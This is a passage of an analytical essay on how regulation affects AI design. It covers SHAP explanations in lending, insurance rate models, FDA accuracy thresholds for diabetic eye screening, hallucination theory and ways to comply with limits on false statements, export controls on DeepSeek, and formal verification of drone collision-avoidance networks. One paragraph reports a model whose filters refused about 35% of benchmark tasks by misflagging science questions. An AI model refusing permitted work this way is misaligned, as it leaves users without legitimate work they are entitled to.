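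Post-hoc explanations removed much of this advantage. A common method is SHAP, which credits each factor with a share of the model's score. It reveals the applicant's details to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each factor makes:

contribution of factor *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

*S* is the set of factors already revealed, and *v* is the model's average score given those factors. Suppose the average score is 70. It drops to 50 if only the missed payments are revealed, to 60 if only the short credit history is revealed, and to 30 if both are. The missed payments lower the score by 20 points if they are revealed first and by 30 if they are revealed second, so SHAP assigns them −25. The credit history lowers it by 10 or 20 points and gets −15. Together they account for the whole drop of 40.

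On an ordinary scorecard, each factor changes the score by the same amount whatever order the factors are considered in. If the comparison is with all applicants, SHAP then gives exactly the shortfalls in the table above, with a minus sign. SHAP extends one of the CFPB's suggested methods to models that have no separate points. The commentary doesn't require any one method and allows others that give substantially similar results. A lender can therefore reasonably argue for using SHAP with boosted trees, although similarity is harder to judge for a model on which the original method doesn't work.

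SHAP avoids ProPublica's mistake because it includes only the factors that the model uses. But applicants still can't learn from it what would happen if they changed something. In the example, the 25 points for missed payments are an average over two orders, so clearing the missed payments might raise the score by more or less than 25 points.

Many lenders also want each factor to push the score in only one direction so that, for instance, another missed payment never improves it. Developers can build this constraint into boosted trees by rejecting any split that violates it. An opinion piece published by the Federalist Society argues that lending law expects such one-way effects because they show people how to become better borrowers, and quotes a paper that calls them essential to the legal requirements. The CFPB's commentary doesn't go that far. It requires lenders to disclose a factor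 such as "age of automobile" even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear. The constraint still makes a lender's reasons easier to defend, but Rudin counts it as a light restriction, well short of full transparency, and a model with hundreds of trees can satisfy it.

Rudin and the Federalist Society writer disagree about what lenders gain from complex models. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to predict defaults with a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well, and that an additive model she helped build won one of the prizes. The Federalist Society piece cites research in which boosted trees predicted best on American credit-card applications. It also cites a study that attributed machine learning's advantage over a conventional model more to new kinds of data than to the method. Additive models could use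 some of that data too. But even a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot to a large bank, so the contest result doesn't show that every lender would willingly give up its black box.

Federal guidance on opaque lending models has become weaker. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on these notices, both withdrawn on 12 May 2025, including one from 2022 specifically on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau had held that lenders could not excuse a failure to give reasons by saying their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The withdrawal doesn't create such an excuse, because the Act, Regulation B and the commentary still require specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three key changes described in Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern discrimination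 claims, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes.

In April 2026, bank regulators also replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that complexity increases a model's risk, and mentions interpretability measures as one way to check whether a model is sound. But it sets no enforceable standards and doesn't cover generative AI. The OCC, which regulates national banks, issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models. None of these documents requires a lender to use an interpretable model.

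### Insurance prices

Insurance regulators can put more pressure on the form of a model, because in many American states they review an insurer's rates as well as its individual decisions. An insurer typically has to show that its rates are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Car insurers commonly calculate prices with a generalized linear model (GLM), which in its usual form multiplies a base price by a number for each factor:

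price = base price × age factor × car factor × area factor

If drivers under 25 have a factor of 1.6, the regulator can ask why they pay 60% more than the base price. Boosted trees may predict claims better, but they have no single number for age that the regulator can question, because the effect of age can change with the car, the area and any other input to the model.

An insurer can get some of the accuracy gain from boosted trees without filing them. Its analysts might use them to discover that young drivers of powerful cars have unusually many accidents, and then add a factor for that combination to the GLM. The regulator still receives a model that people can read. If analysts add dozens of such combinations, however, the table of factors becomes hard to follow too.

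It is hard to tell how much rate review has slowed the adoption of boosted trees, because GLMs were standard in insurance before boosted trees became popular, and insurers built their pricing software and staff training around GLMs. The effect of review also depends on the regulator. A regulator who requires a table of factors restricts the model, while one who accepts boosted trees with post-hoc explanations applies something closer to the lending rule.

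### Screening for diabetic eye disease

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set numerical accuracy thresholds for IDx-DR, a medical AI system with a partly interpretable design. IDx-DR, which the FDA cleared in April 2018, was the first AI system that could detect diabetic retinopathy without a doctor reading the images. The disease damages the retina and can blind people with diabetes. According to the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the trial thresholds were 85% for sensitivity (another name for recall) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of healthy patients the system correctly identifies as healthy).

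The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites, and 819 had fully analysable results. Specialist graders, who didn't see the system's answers, judged more detailed images of the same eyes. IDx-DR found 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, or 87.4%, and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others. The trial's paper, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, gives slightly different figures of 87.2% and 90.7%. It also reports that in earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same standard. IDx-DR narrowly passed the threshold for sensitivity, the share of cases found. The 95% confidence interval around the 87.4% figure ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the system's true sensitivity could have been below the threshold.

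IDx-DR looks for the disease in roughly the way a specialist does. The University of Iowa (2018) says that it has separate detectors for the lesions characteristic of the disease. The university is not a neutral source, since one of its professors founded the company, but the FDA also says in its summary that the system can analyse the specific features that matter to a retina specialist. A doctor could in principle check whether the system had reported bleeding where there was none, although the inner workings of the bleeding detector could still be opaque.

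The design may have helped the company with the FDA. According to the summary, future improvements to the algorithm would follow "a consistent medically relevant framework", and a regulator who knows what each part does can more easily judge whether an update is safe. But the FDA didn't require lesion detectors. For this type of device, it requires a full description of the algorithm, clinical evidence of accuracy with confidence intervals, and training for the people who take the pictures. A company could meet all of these requirements with a single neural network that goes straight from image to diagnosis.

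Such networks were already performing well in research. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* describes a 2016 Google study in which a network trained on more than 128,000 images reached a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity above 93%. The FDA later cleared two rivals to IDx-DR, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* lists a reported sensitivity of 96% and specificity of 88% for EyeArt, but it was tested on different patients, so the figures don't show which system is better. The FDA's conditions did not require either rival to copy IDx-DR's use of separate lesion detectors, and it is unclear whether either did.

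The thresholds also seem to have been somewhat flexible for AEYE-DS. Innolitics reports that the AEYE-DS study enrolled 531 people, and that only 57 people in the main analysis, which used one image per eye, had the disease. With two images per eye, specificity fell slightly short of its preset goal. The summary treats this as harmless on the grounds that sensitivity was high and the system would therefore not miss sick patients.

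Trial results also leave out some of the cases clinics have to deal with. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* found that sensitivity and specificity fell when researchers included patients with no image or with one the system could not analyse. A threshold that counted those patients would have given the company a stronger reason to improve how the system handled poor images, but still no reason to prefer lesion detectors.

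### Rules that restrict the model

*Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) offers a simple way to tell which explanation rules will affect design, by checking whether any accurate models satisfy the rule. A company has to give up accuracy to comply only if none do. Many post-hoc explanation methods work on any model, so a rule that accepts them excludes almost no models. A more demanding rule can restrict the choice of model indirectly. For example, if developers had to give hospitals a reliable margin of error with each prediction, they might prefer logistic regression, because its margins of error have a firmer theoretical basis than those of deep networks.

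Restricting the model directly is harder for the regulator. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) favours rules that apply after a company has trained a model but before the company uses it, when the regulator can examine the actual model and prevent harm. Checking that a model is one of an approved list of simple types may take little work. Checking whether the same data would have supported a better model can take much more, because the regulator needs the training data and people who can work with them. Rudin's ban would require the second check, since somebody must find out whether an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

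A legislature would also have to decide what "equally accurate" means. If it allowed no margin, a company could keep its black box by beating the interpretable model by a tenth of a percentage point. With a five-point margin, the law would ban some black boxes that make noticeably fewer mistakes than the interpretable model. The right margin probably differs between a loan and a cancer test, so a single figure for all high-stakes decisions would be hard to defend.

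Rudin's reporting rule avoids this problem but leaves the search to the company, which has little reason to search well. On the dataset labelled CA, a seller could truthfully report that logistic regression scored 0.358 and its own black box scored 0.974, without ever trying the decision tree that scored 0.932. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to make companies more careful. This pressure would work better if outsiders could test the company's claim, as they could in FICO's contest. Releasing loan or medical records would raise privacy problems, but a regulator could let approved researchers use them under supervision.

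## How would developers of language models meet a limit on false statements?

Large language models have no interpretable substitute, so a limit on false statements would apply to opaque systems that companies already sell. Developers could try to comply in at least six ways. The cheaper ones don't change the models' architecture, and how well they work depends partly on why the models hallucinate.

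### Where false statements come from

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to imitate an enormous collection of text. In post-training, the developers turn it into a useful assistant, partly by rewarding good answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both stages contribute to hallucination.

For pretraining, they start from a task that is easier than writing, which is to sort statements into valid ones and plausible errors. A model that can't tell them apart will sometimes write the errors. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound, which in simplified form is:

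share of outputs that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

Half of the statements in the sorting task are valid and half are random errors. If a model sorts 10% of them wrongly, at least about 20% of what it writes will be false. If it can only guess, it sorts half of them wrongly, and nearly everything it writes on the subject will be false. These figures are approximate because the full formula subtracts two corrections. The first is small when a question has far more wrong answers than right ones, as a question about a birthday does. The second is small when the model is calibrated, which means roughly that 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely are true. Because pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, it also tends to produce models that make errors.

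Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling from millions of examples, but no rule predicts a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They use Alan Turing's method of estimating, from the share of facts that appear once, how often the model will encounter a fact that never appeared. When they asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

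This is a reason to doubt that a limit on false statements would favour a new architecture. The proof doesn't depend on the model being a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, or even on it predicting the next word. Any other network trained on the same text would be missing the same birthdays.

Some errors come from a model's design. The language models of the 1980s predicted each word from the previous two, so they couldn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "out of". But developers can sometimes fix such errors without a new architecture. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture but reasons step by step, spelled out the word and counted one D.

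Post-training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers compete on these scores, so they have a reason to build models that guess.

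### A score that makes guessing costly

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model gains by answering only when its confidence is above the target.

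With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, apparently by mistake, since that penalty would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.) A model with 80% confidence gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points.

A regulator could use the same formula, with a higher *t* for medical advice than for film trivia. The penalty would then serve the same purpose as the extra weight on a missed melanoma, and people would disagree about its size for the same reasons. Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the application and the user. They think even an arbitrary target is useful in a benchmark if the instructions state it. A legislature would find an arbitrary target harder to defend.

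### How often current models are wrong

The table gives results from three tests of difficult factual questions. The SimpleQA figures come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, and the 100Q-Hard figures from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of an Anthropic report. The last two rows are calculated from scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test the firm updated in October 2026. In those rows, "no answer" includes partial answers.

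| Model and test | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100Q-Hard | 60% | 27% | 13% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, by about nine percentage points, but Gemini declined far more of the questions it would have got wrong. Which model is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With a 3-point deduction for each one, Fable would score about 2 per 100 questions and Gemini about 45.

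A law would also have to specify what the number of wrong answers is divided by. Gemini was wrong on 5% of all the questions and 7% of those it answered. Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model didn't get right. That rate is 11% for Gemini and about 69% for Fable, even though Fable got only 22% of all the questions wrong.

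These questions are hard on purpose, so the rates don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the tests may also mark some correct answers as wrong, because an answer key may not list every valid wording. But models aren't perfectly reliable on easy questions either. The best model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

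Developers have improved their models quickly without a legal limit. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero on its test, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a version of the test after the firm had removed the questions that had become too easy.

### Refusing more questions

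The easiest way to comply is to have the model decline more often. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions it was asked. Its rate of wrong answers was 49 percentage points lower than that of the older o4-mini, while its rate of right answers was only two points lower. They are different models, so abstention may not explain the whole drop in errors. GPT-5-thinking-mini was also still wrong in more than half of the answers it gave. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost three and declining scored zero, it would score −56 per 100 questions, compared with −201 for o4-mini and 0 for a program that always replies "I don't know".

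Developers can change how confident a model must be to answer rather than decline. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, by default answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. When the researchers told it to use a different threshold, its behaviour changed in the right direction, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. Such instructions cost developers almost nothing, and Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, cites a study by First Page Sage, a marketing agency, in which one instruction to flag uncertainty cut hallucinations by 26.9%.

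Researchers can also intervene inside the network, with uneven results. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) tried this on ten open models. Tripling the strength of the intervention cut Qwen 4B's rate of wrongly committing to an answer from 38% to 15%, but Gemma 4B's only from 43% to 41%. At extreme strengths, Qwen's rate went back up to 38%.

Abstaining when unsure doesn't prevent errors that a model is confident about, such as popular misconceptions that appear throughout its training text. A model can also answer confidently when it is unsure, as Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 did in a surprising number of cases.

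Suppose a company tests its well-calibrated chatbot on 1,000 questions and sorts the questions by the chatbot's confidence in its answers.

| Model's confidence | Questions | Right if it answers | Wrong if it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 |

The model makes 280 false statements if it answers everything and 140 if it declines the 200 questions in the bottom row. Declining those questions halves the company's false statements without teaching the model anything, but users lose 60 right answers. To get down to 20 false statements, the model would have to decline 600 questions, 340 of which it would have got right. If the law allowed no false statements, the company could comply only by having the model decline everything.

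MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. It is a tiny model that can hold few of the answers, so it must have kept its rate low by declining nearly every question.

A limit on false statements therefore needs a limit on refusals as well, as China's chatbot tests already have. Suppose the law allowed at most 60 false statements and 200 refusals per 1,000 questions. With 200 refusals, the invented model would make 140 false statements, so the company would have to make it answer correctly more often. The law could instead set a minimum score under Kalai and colleagues' formula. With *t* = 0.75, the model does best by answering only the questions in the top two rows, which scores 540 − 3 × 60 = 360 points. Refusing every question scores zero, so a minimum of 500 would rule out both a chatbot that does that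 and the invented model in its current form.

The refusal limit should count only questions that have an answer the model could reasonably give. OpenAI notes that some questions can't be answered, because the information doesn't exist or the question is ambiguous. If refusals on those counted too, the law would push companies back towards building models that guess.

Customers also set a limit, and developers don't always make their models more cautious. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor when answering factual questions from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same.

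### Five more expensive ways to comply

Companies rarely publish what such changes cost them, so this ordering by cost is approximate. After abstention, the cheapest step is probably to narrow the permitted uses. For example, a developer could exclude the EU AI Act's high-risk uses in its terms of service. This would keep its chatbot outside the accuracy requirement, and the developer would lose only the sales for those uses. Enforcing the exclusion with a filter costs more, because filters also block legitimate work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on one benchmark and handed them to an older model, because it flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic built those filters for safety rather than accuracy, but a filter meant to keep a chatbot out of medicine or law could make similar mistakes.

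Search with citations supplies facts that the model never learned, so it addresses the birthday problem directly. Blake reports that combining web search with longer reasoning cut hallucinations to 8.6% in the First Page Sage study. First Page Sage is a marketing agency, so the figure is a rough guide at best. The developer pays for each search and for the extra text the model processes, and users wait longer. The model can also misstate the contents of the page it cites.

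Developers could use a citation check to catch fabricated court citations. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 American court cases involving citations that AI had fabricated, up from about 200 a year earlier. A simple lookup can establish that a cited case exists, but it is much harder to check automatically whether the case supports the lawyer's argument.

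A company could also have a second model check the first one's answers. Kalai and colleagues' proof gives some reason to expect this to help, because judging a statement is easier than producing a valid one. But a checker trained on the same text will lack many of the same facts, unless it can search. Kalai and colleagues also warn that language models used to grade benchmark answers sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct.

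There is little good public data on how many false statements checkers remove, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are false, and the checker blocks 70 of those along with 45 of the 900 true ones. Users then see 885 answers, 30 of them false, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 3.4%. If the checker is as large as the model it checks, it may cost nearly as much to run.

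Developers can retrain a model for calibration, which changes its internal numbers but keeps its architecture. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models with a reward for "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. OpenAI argues that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, since a model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori. However, ordinary post-training can weaken calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer. Retraining is mostly a one-off cost, so a company that serves billions of answers may find it cheaper than running a checker on every one.

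Changing the architecture is the most expensive option and has the least evidence behind it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system made of a question-answer database and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. But it could answer only a fixed set of questions and well-formed calculations. Formal proof checkers can rule out some errors in mathematics and code, but they can't check facts such as a person's birthday. No developer seems to have shown that a new architecture can answer as wide a range of open-ended questions as current models do with far fewer falsehoods. A company under a strict limit would therefore try the other five methods first, probably several at once.

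### A legal duty to tell the truth

The Oxford researchers Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) think the law should change how companies develop these models. (This is Chris Russell, not the Stuart Russell who testified to the Senate.) Their concern in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* is careless speech, their term for inaccurate, one-sided or biased output that sounds convincing. They argue that its damage to shared knowledge builds up slowly, even when no single answer injures anyone.

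They find that EU law hardly covers this. The AI Act requires companies to tell users they are talking to a chatbot, which doesn't help anyone judge whether an answer is true. Under liability rules, a claimant has to prove a specific harm and trace it to a specific output. The Digital Services Act was written for platforms that host other people's content, and its definitions of misinformation don't fit well either.

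One promising precedent for a limit on false statements is a German case about Google's autocomplete function. A businessman sued in 2011 because Google suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed his name. Germany's Federal Court of Justice eventually agreed that this infringed his rights. It reasoned that users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the search, even though Google based its suggestions on what other people had typed. But the court required Google to act only after it learned of a problem, and the suggestions had damaged a particular man's reputation, which most hallucinations don't do.

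Wachter and colleagues propose a new duty to minimise careless speech. Developers would have to take steps to align their models with the truth, draw on diverse and representative sources, report publicly on how they do so, and involve the public on contentious topics. In Coglianese's terms, this is management-based regulation because it prescribes a process and does not set a maximum error rate.

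They want the duty to redirect development because "guardrails alone cannot change the path currently being taken, only make it safer." Yet the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) mentions fact checking and confidence scores built into outputs, and a company could add both to an existing model. Because the duty sets no threshold, a developer that added them and published a careful report would have a good case that it had complied.

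One objection is that the duty would make someone the judge of what is true. Wachter and colleagues answer that no single body, public or private, should have that role, and that the duty concerns how developers investigate and justify claims. This answer works better for disputed history than for the errors in the benchmarks. Public consultation can't settle whether a court case exists, and a wider range of sources won't help with a birthday that appears in only one source.

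Developers could also object that the duty restricts their freedom to run a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Wachter and colleagues concede that the restriction would be hard to justify on the grounds the EU's top court has accepted before. But they argue that careless speech harms society as a whole, much as pollution does, and that the law already limits businesses to protect public health and the environment. The comparison is weaker because, as they say, the damage from careless speech is hard to measure.

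Lyons would rely mostly on existing statutes, and so would presumably see no need for a new duty. But Wachter and colleagues' survey suggests that, at least in the EU, existing statutes would leave most false statements without a remedy.

### DeepSeek and the chip controls

A company can respond to any of these rules with add-ons. American export controls on AI chips are closer to a limit that no add-on can meet, because adding a filter to a model doesn't make the chips faster. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version made for China. The H800's links to other chips in the same machine run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), writing for DeepSeek in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, attribute the slower links to "regulatory compliance" and describe several design choices as responses to the hardware.

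One of these choices is part of the model itself. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a network that contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. For each piece of a word, it picks eight of 256 experts, plus one that it always uses. In the setup that Zhao and colleagues describe, the experts sit on eight machines, so a piece might have to travel to all eight over slow connections. DeepSeek limited each piece to experts on at most four machines, which at least halves the worst-case traffic.

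During training, DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, which splits a single calculation across several chips, because it works badly over slow links. Careful use of memory made this possible, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company deployed only about 2,000 chips on a type of network that could have connected 16,384, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints".

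*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes much further and states that the controls forced DeepSeek's efficiency innovations. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on better chips. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was chip bans, not money. But a comparison between two companies can't separate the effect of the controls from differences in skill, timing or budget.

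DeepSeek's own account supports a narrower claim, that the controls may have made savings in computation and memory more urgent. The two main features of V3's architecture, the mixture of experts and a method of compressing the model's working memory, came from V2, which DeepSeek also developed under the controls. Zhao and colleagues justify both features mainly by cost and memory. For each word-piece, V3 needs about a tenth of the computation that the largest Llama 3.1 needs, and 70 kilobytes of working memory instead of 516. Any company that pays for computing would want those savings, and Google researchers had used mixtures of experts in language models in 2017, years before the controls.

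Even the four-machine restriction is weaker evidence than it looks that export controls shaped the model's design. The restriction reduces traffic between machines, but the H800, the export version of the chip, has slower links within each machine. Those links are still about four times as fast as the links between machines. On the unrestricted chip they would be about nine times as fast, so the restriction would have made sense there too. DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism is easier to trace to the controls, but it concerns training rather than the model's architecture.

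The controls may also have prevented other innovations, although nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. Researchers need computing power to try out new algorithms, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that restricting it may slow their progress.

The DeepSeek case therefore shows that engineers adapt a design to a limit they can't get around, but not that such a limit produces a new architecture. DeepSeek's engineers also had an advantage that chatbot developers would lack under a strict accuracy mandate, because they knew exactly how fast the chips were and could test each change on small models first. Chatbot developers would face a limit they couldn't get around only if a legislature capped refusals and set the limit on false statements below what search, checkers and retraining can reach. They would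 then have to find a design that nobody has yet demonstrated.

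## Would a requirement of proof favour hybrid systems?

A legislature that wants an error rate too low to test could require a mathematical proof instead. A developer can prove something about the model itself, for example that a network steering a drone never ignores an aircraft straight ahead. Or the developer can leave the model unproved and have a separate program check each output, such as code the model has written. Proofs about models have so far worked only for small networks, so a law requiring them would favour small networks or simple backup systems. Proofs about outputs work with the largest language models, and companies already produce them with their general-purpose models.

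### Proofs about the network itself

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. It uses the distance, direction and speed of a nearby aircraft to pick one of five pieces of advice: carry on ("clear of conflict"), or turn left or right, weakly or strongly. Engineers first calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains that the table was too large for the computers on existing aircraft, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it.

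In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype in which 45 networks replaced the table, reducing the memory needed from more than 2 gigabytes to less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 nodes in six hidden layers. If the nodes are split evenly between layers, each network has about 13,000 learned numbers, compared with billions in a large language model.

The networks saved memory but made certification harder. An engineer can check every entry in a table, but a network also gives advice for situations between its training examples, and some of that advice may be bad. Testers had earlier put the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if they had chosen the encounters at random and all had gone well, they could have concluded only that fewer than about 1 in 500,000 encounters go wrong.

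Reluplex, the method that Katz and colleagues developed, searches for an input that makes a network break a stated rule. If it can show that no such input exists, it has proved that the network follows the rule. The method relies on the simplicity of each node, which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once the solver sets which nodes are on (passing on a positive total) and which are off, the network becomes a set of linear equations and limits, which computers handle well.

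Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input *x* and two nodes, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). The output is their sum. Suppose a rule says that the output must never exceed 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. The solver can go through the cases:

| Nodes that are on | Inputs this allows | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Only max(0, *x*) | Above 0, up to 1 | *x*, so at most 1 |
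| Only max(0, −*x*) | From −1 to just below 0 | −*x*, so at most 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

No case breaks the rule, so the rule holds for every number between −1 and 1, although nobody has tested a single one.

With 300 nodes there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so no computer could check them all. Reluplex starts with a trial solution in which some nodes' outputs don't match their inputs, and repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for a node it has already repaired five times. It also calculates the range of values each node can receive, because a node whose total must be positive needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the nodes, these ranges determined whether each of the others was on or off.

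The table shows some of the properties they tested on the ACAS Xu networks:

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the safe side of a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 8 hours and 3 hours |
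| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical gap is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Ran out of time on the one network tested | – |
| If the vertical gap is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found in the one network tested | 11 hours |

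Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and 35 networks failed it. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they sometimes kept recommending a turn. These failures turned out to be acceptable, so the fault was in the written requirement.

These results have limits even for ACAS Xu. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to save time, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee a correct result. The proofs also cover only the networks, so a faulty sensor could still cause a collision.

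Much larger networks are even harder to verify. Katz and colleagues show that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the worst cases can become impractical as the network grows. Researchers are still extending the technique. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks, which are often used on images. Nobody seems to have proved a comparable property for a whole large language model, which is many thousands of times bigger and uses operations that don't reduce to an on-off choice between straight lines.

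Even with unlimited computing power, developers would still have to define what to prove. The ACAS Xu properties are about distances, angles and speeds, which engineers can write as formulas. Stuart Russell wanted developers to prove that their systems will not defame real people, but nobody has a formula that separates defamation from fair criticism in ordinary English. Nobody has one for a fair summary or sound legal advice either. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* says that "a requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection." It also gives the example of "drive safely", which developers must convert into precise mathematics before a machine can follow it, and warns that a wrong conversion produces unintended behaviour.

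A requirement to prove properties of the model might favour a design with no neural network. Engineers chose networks for ACAS Xu to save memory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes shrinking the original table with a binary decision diagram, which stores it as a series of yes-or-no questions and merges branches that lead to the same answers. If regulators demanded proof and the diagram were small enough, there would be much less reason to use the networks.

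### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators don't generally require developers to prove properties of a neural network. For large passenger aircraft, they expect any catastrophic failure to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than one in a billion flight hours. A company that relied on test flights alone would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure to show this. Regulators therefore also examine how a company develops its software, and expect it to trace the code to written requirements. Developers can't trace a network's learned numbers this way, because no requirement specifies that a particular number should be 0.37.

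The European Union Aviation Safety Agency addressed this gap in guidance published in 2024. It asks developers to define the conditions in which a machine-learning system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and provide evidence that the system will perform well on new data. Formal verification is one way to provide such evidence. In a roadmap published the same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue, and plans to start with uses where a failure would do less harm. Neither document prescribes small networks, though a developer will find it easier to gather strong evidence about a small network than about a large one.

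A company can also pair a complex controller with a simple backup, an arrangement that engineers call run-time assurance. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes how to do it. The complex controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave a safe range. If so, the monitor switches control to the backup, which engineers can verify with conventional methods. Engineers then need proofs only for the monitor and the backup, so the complex controller can be a neural network of any size.

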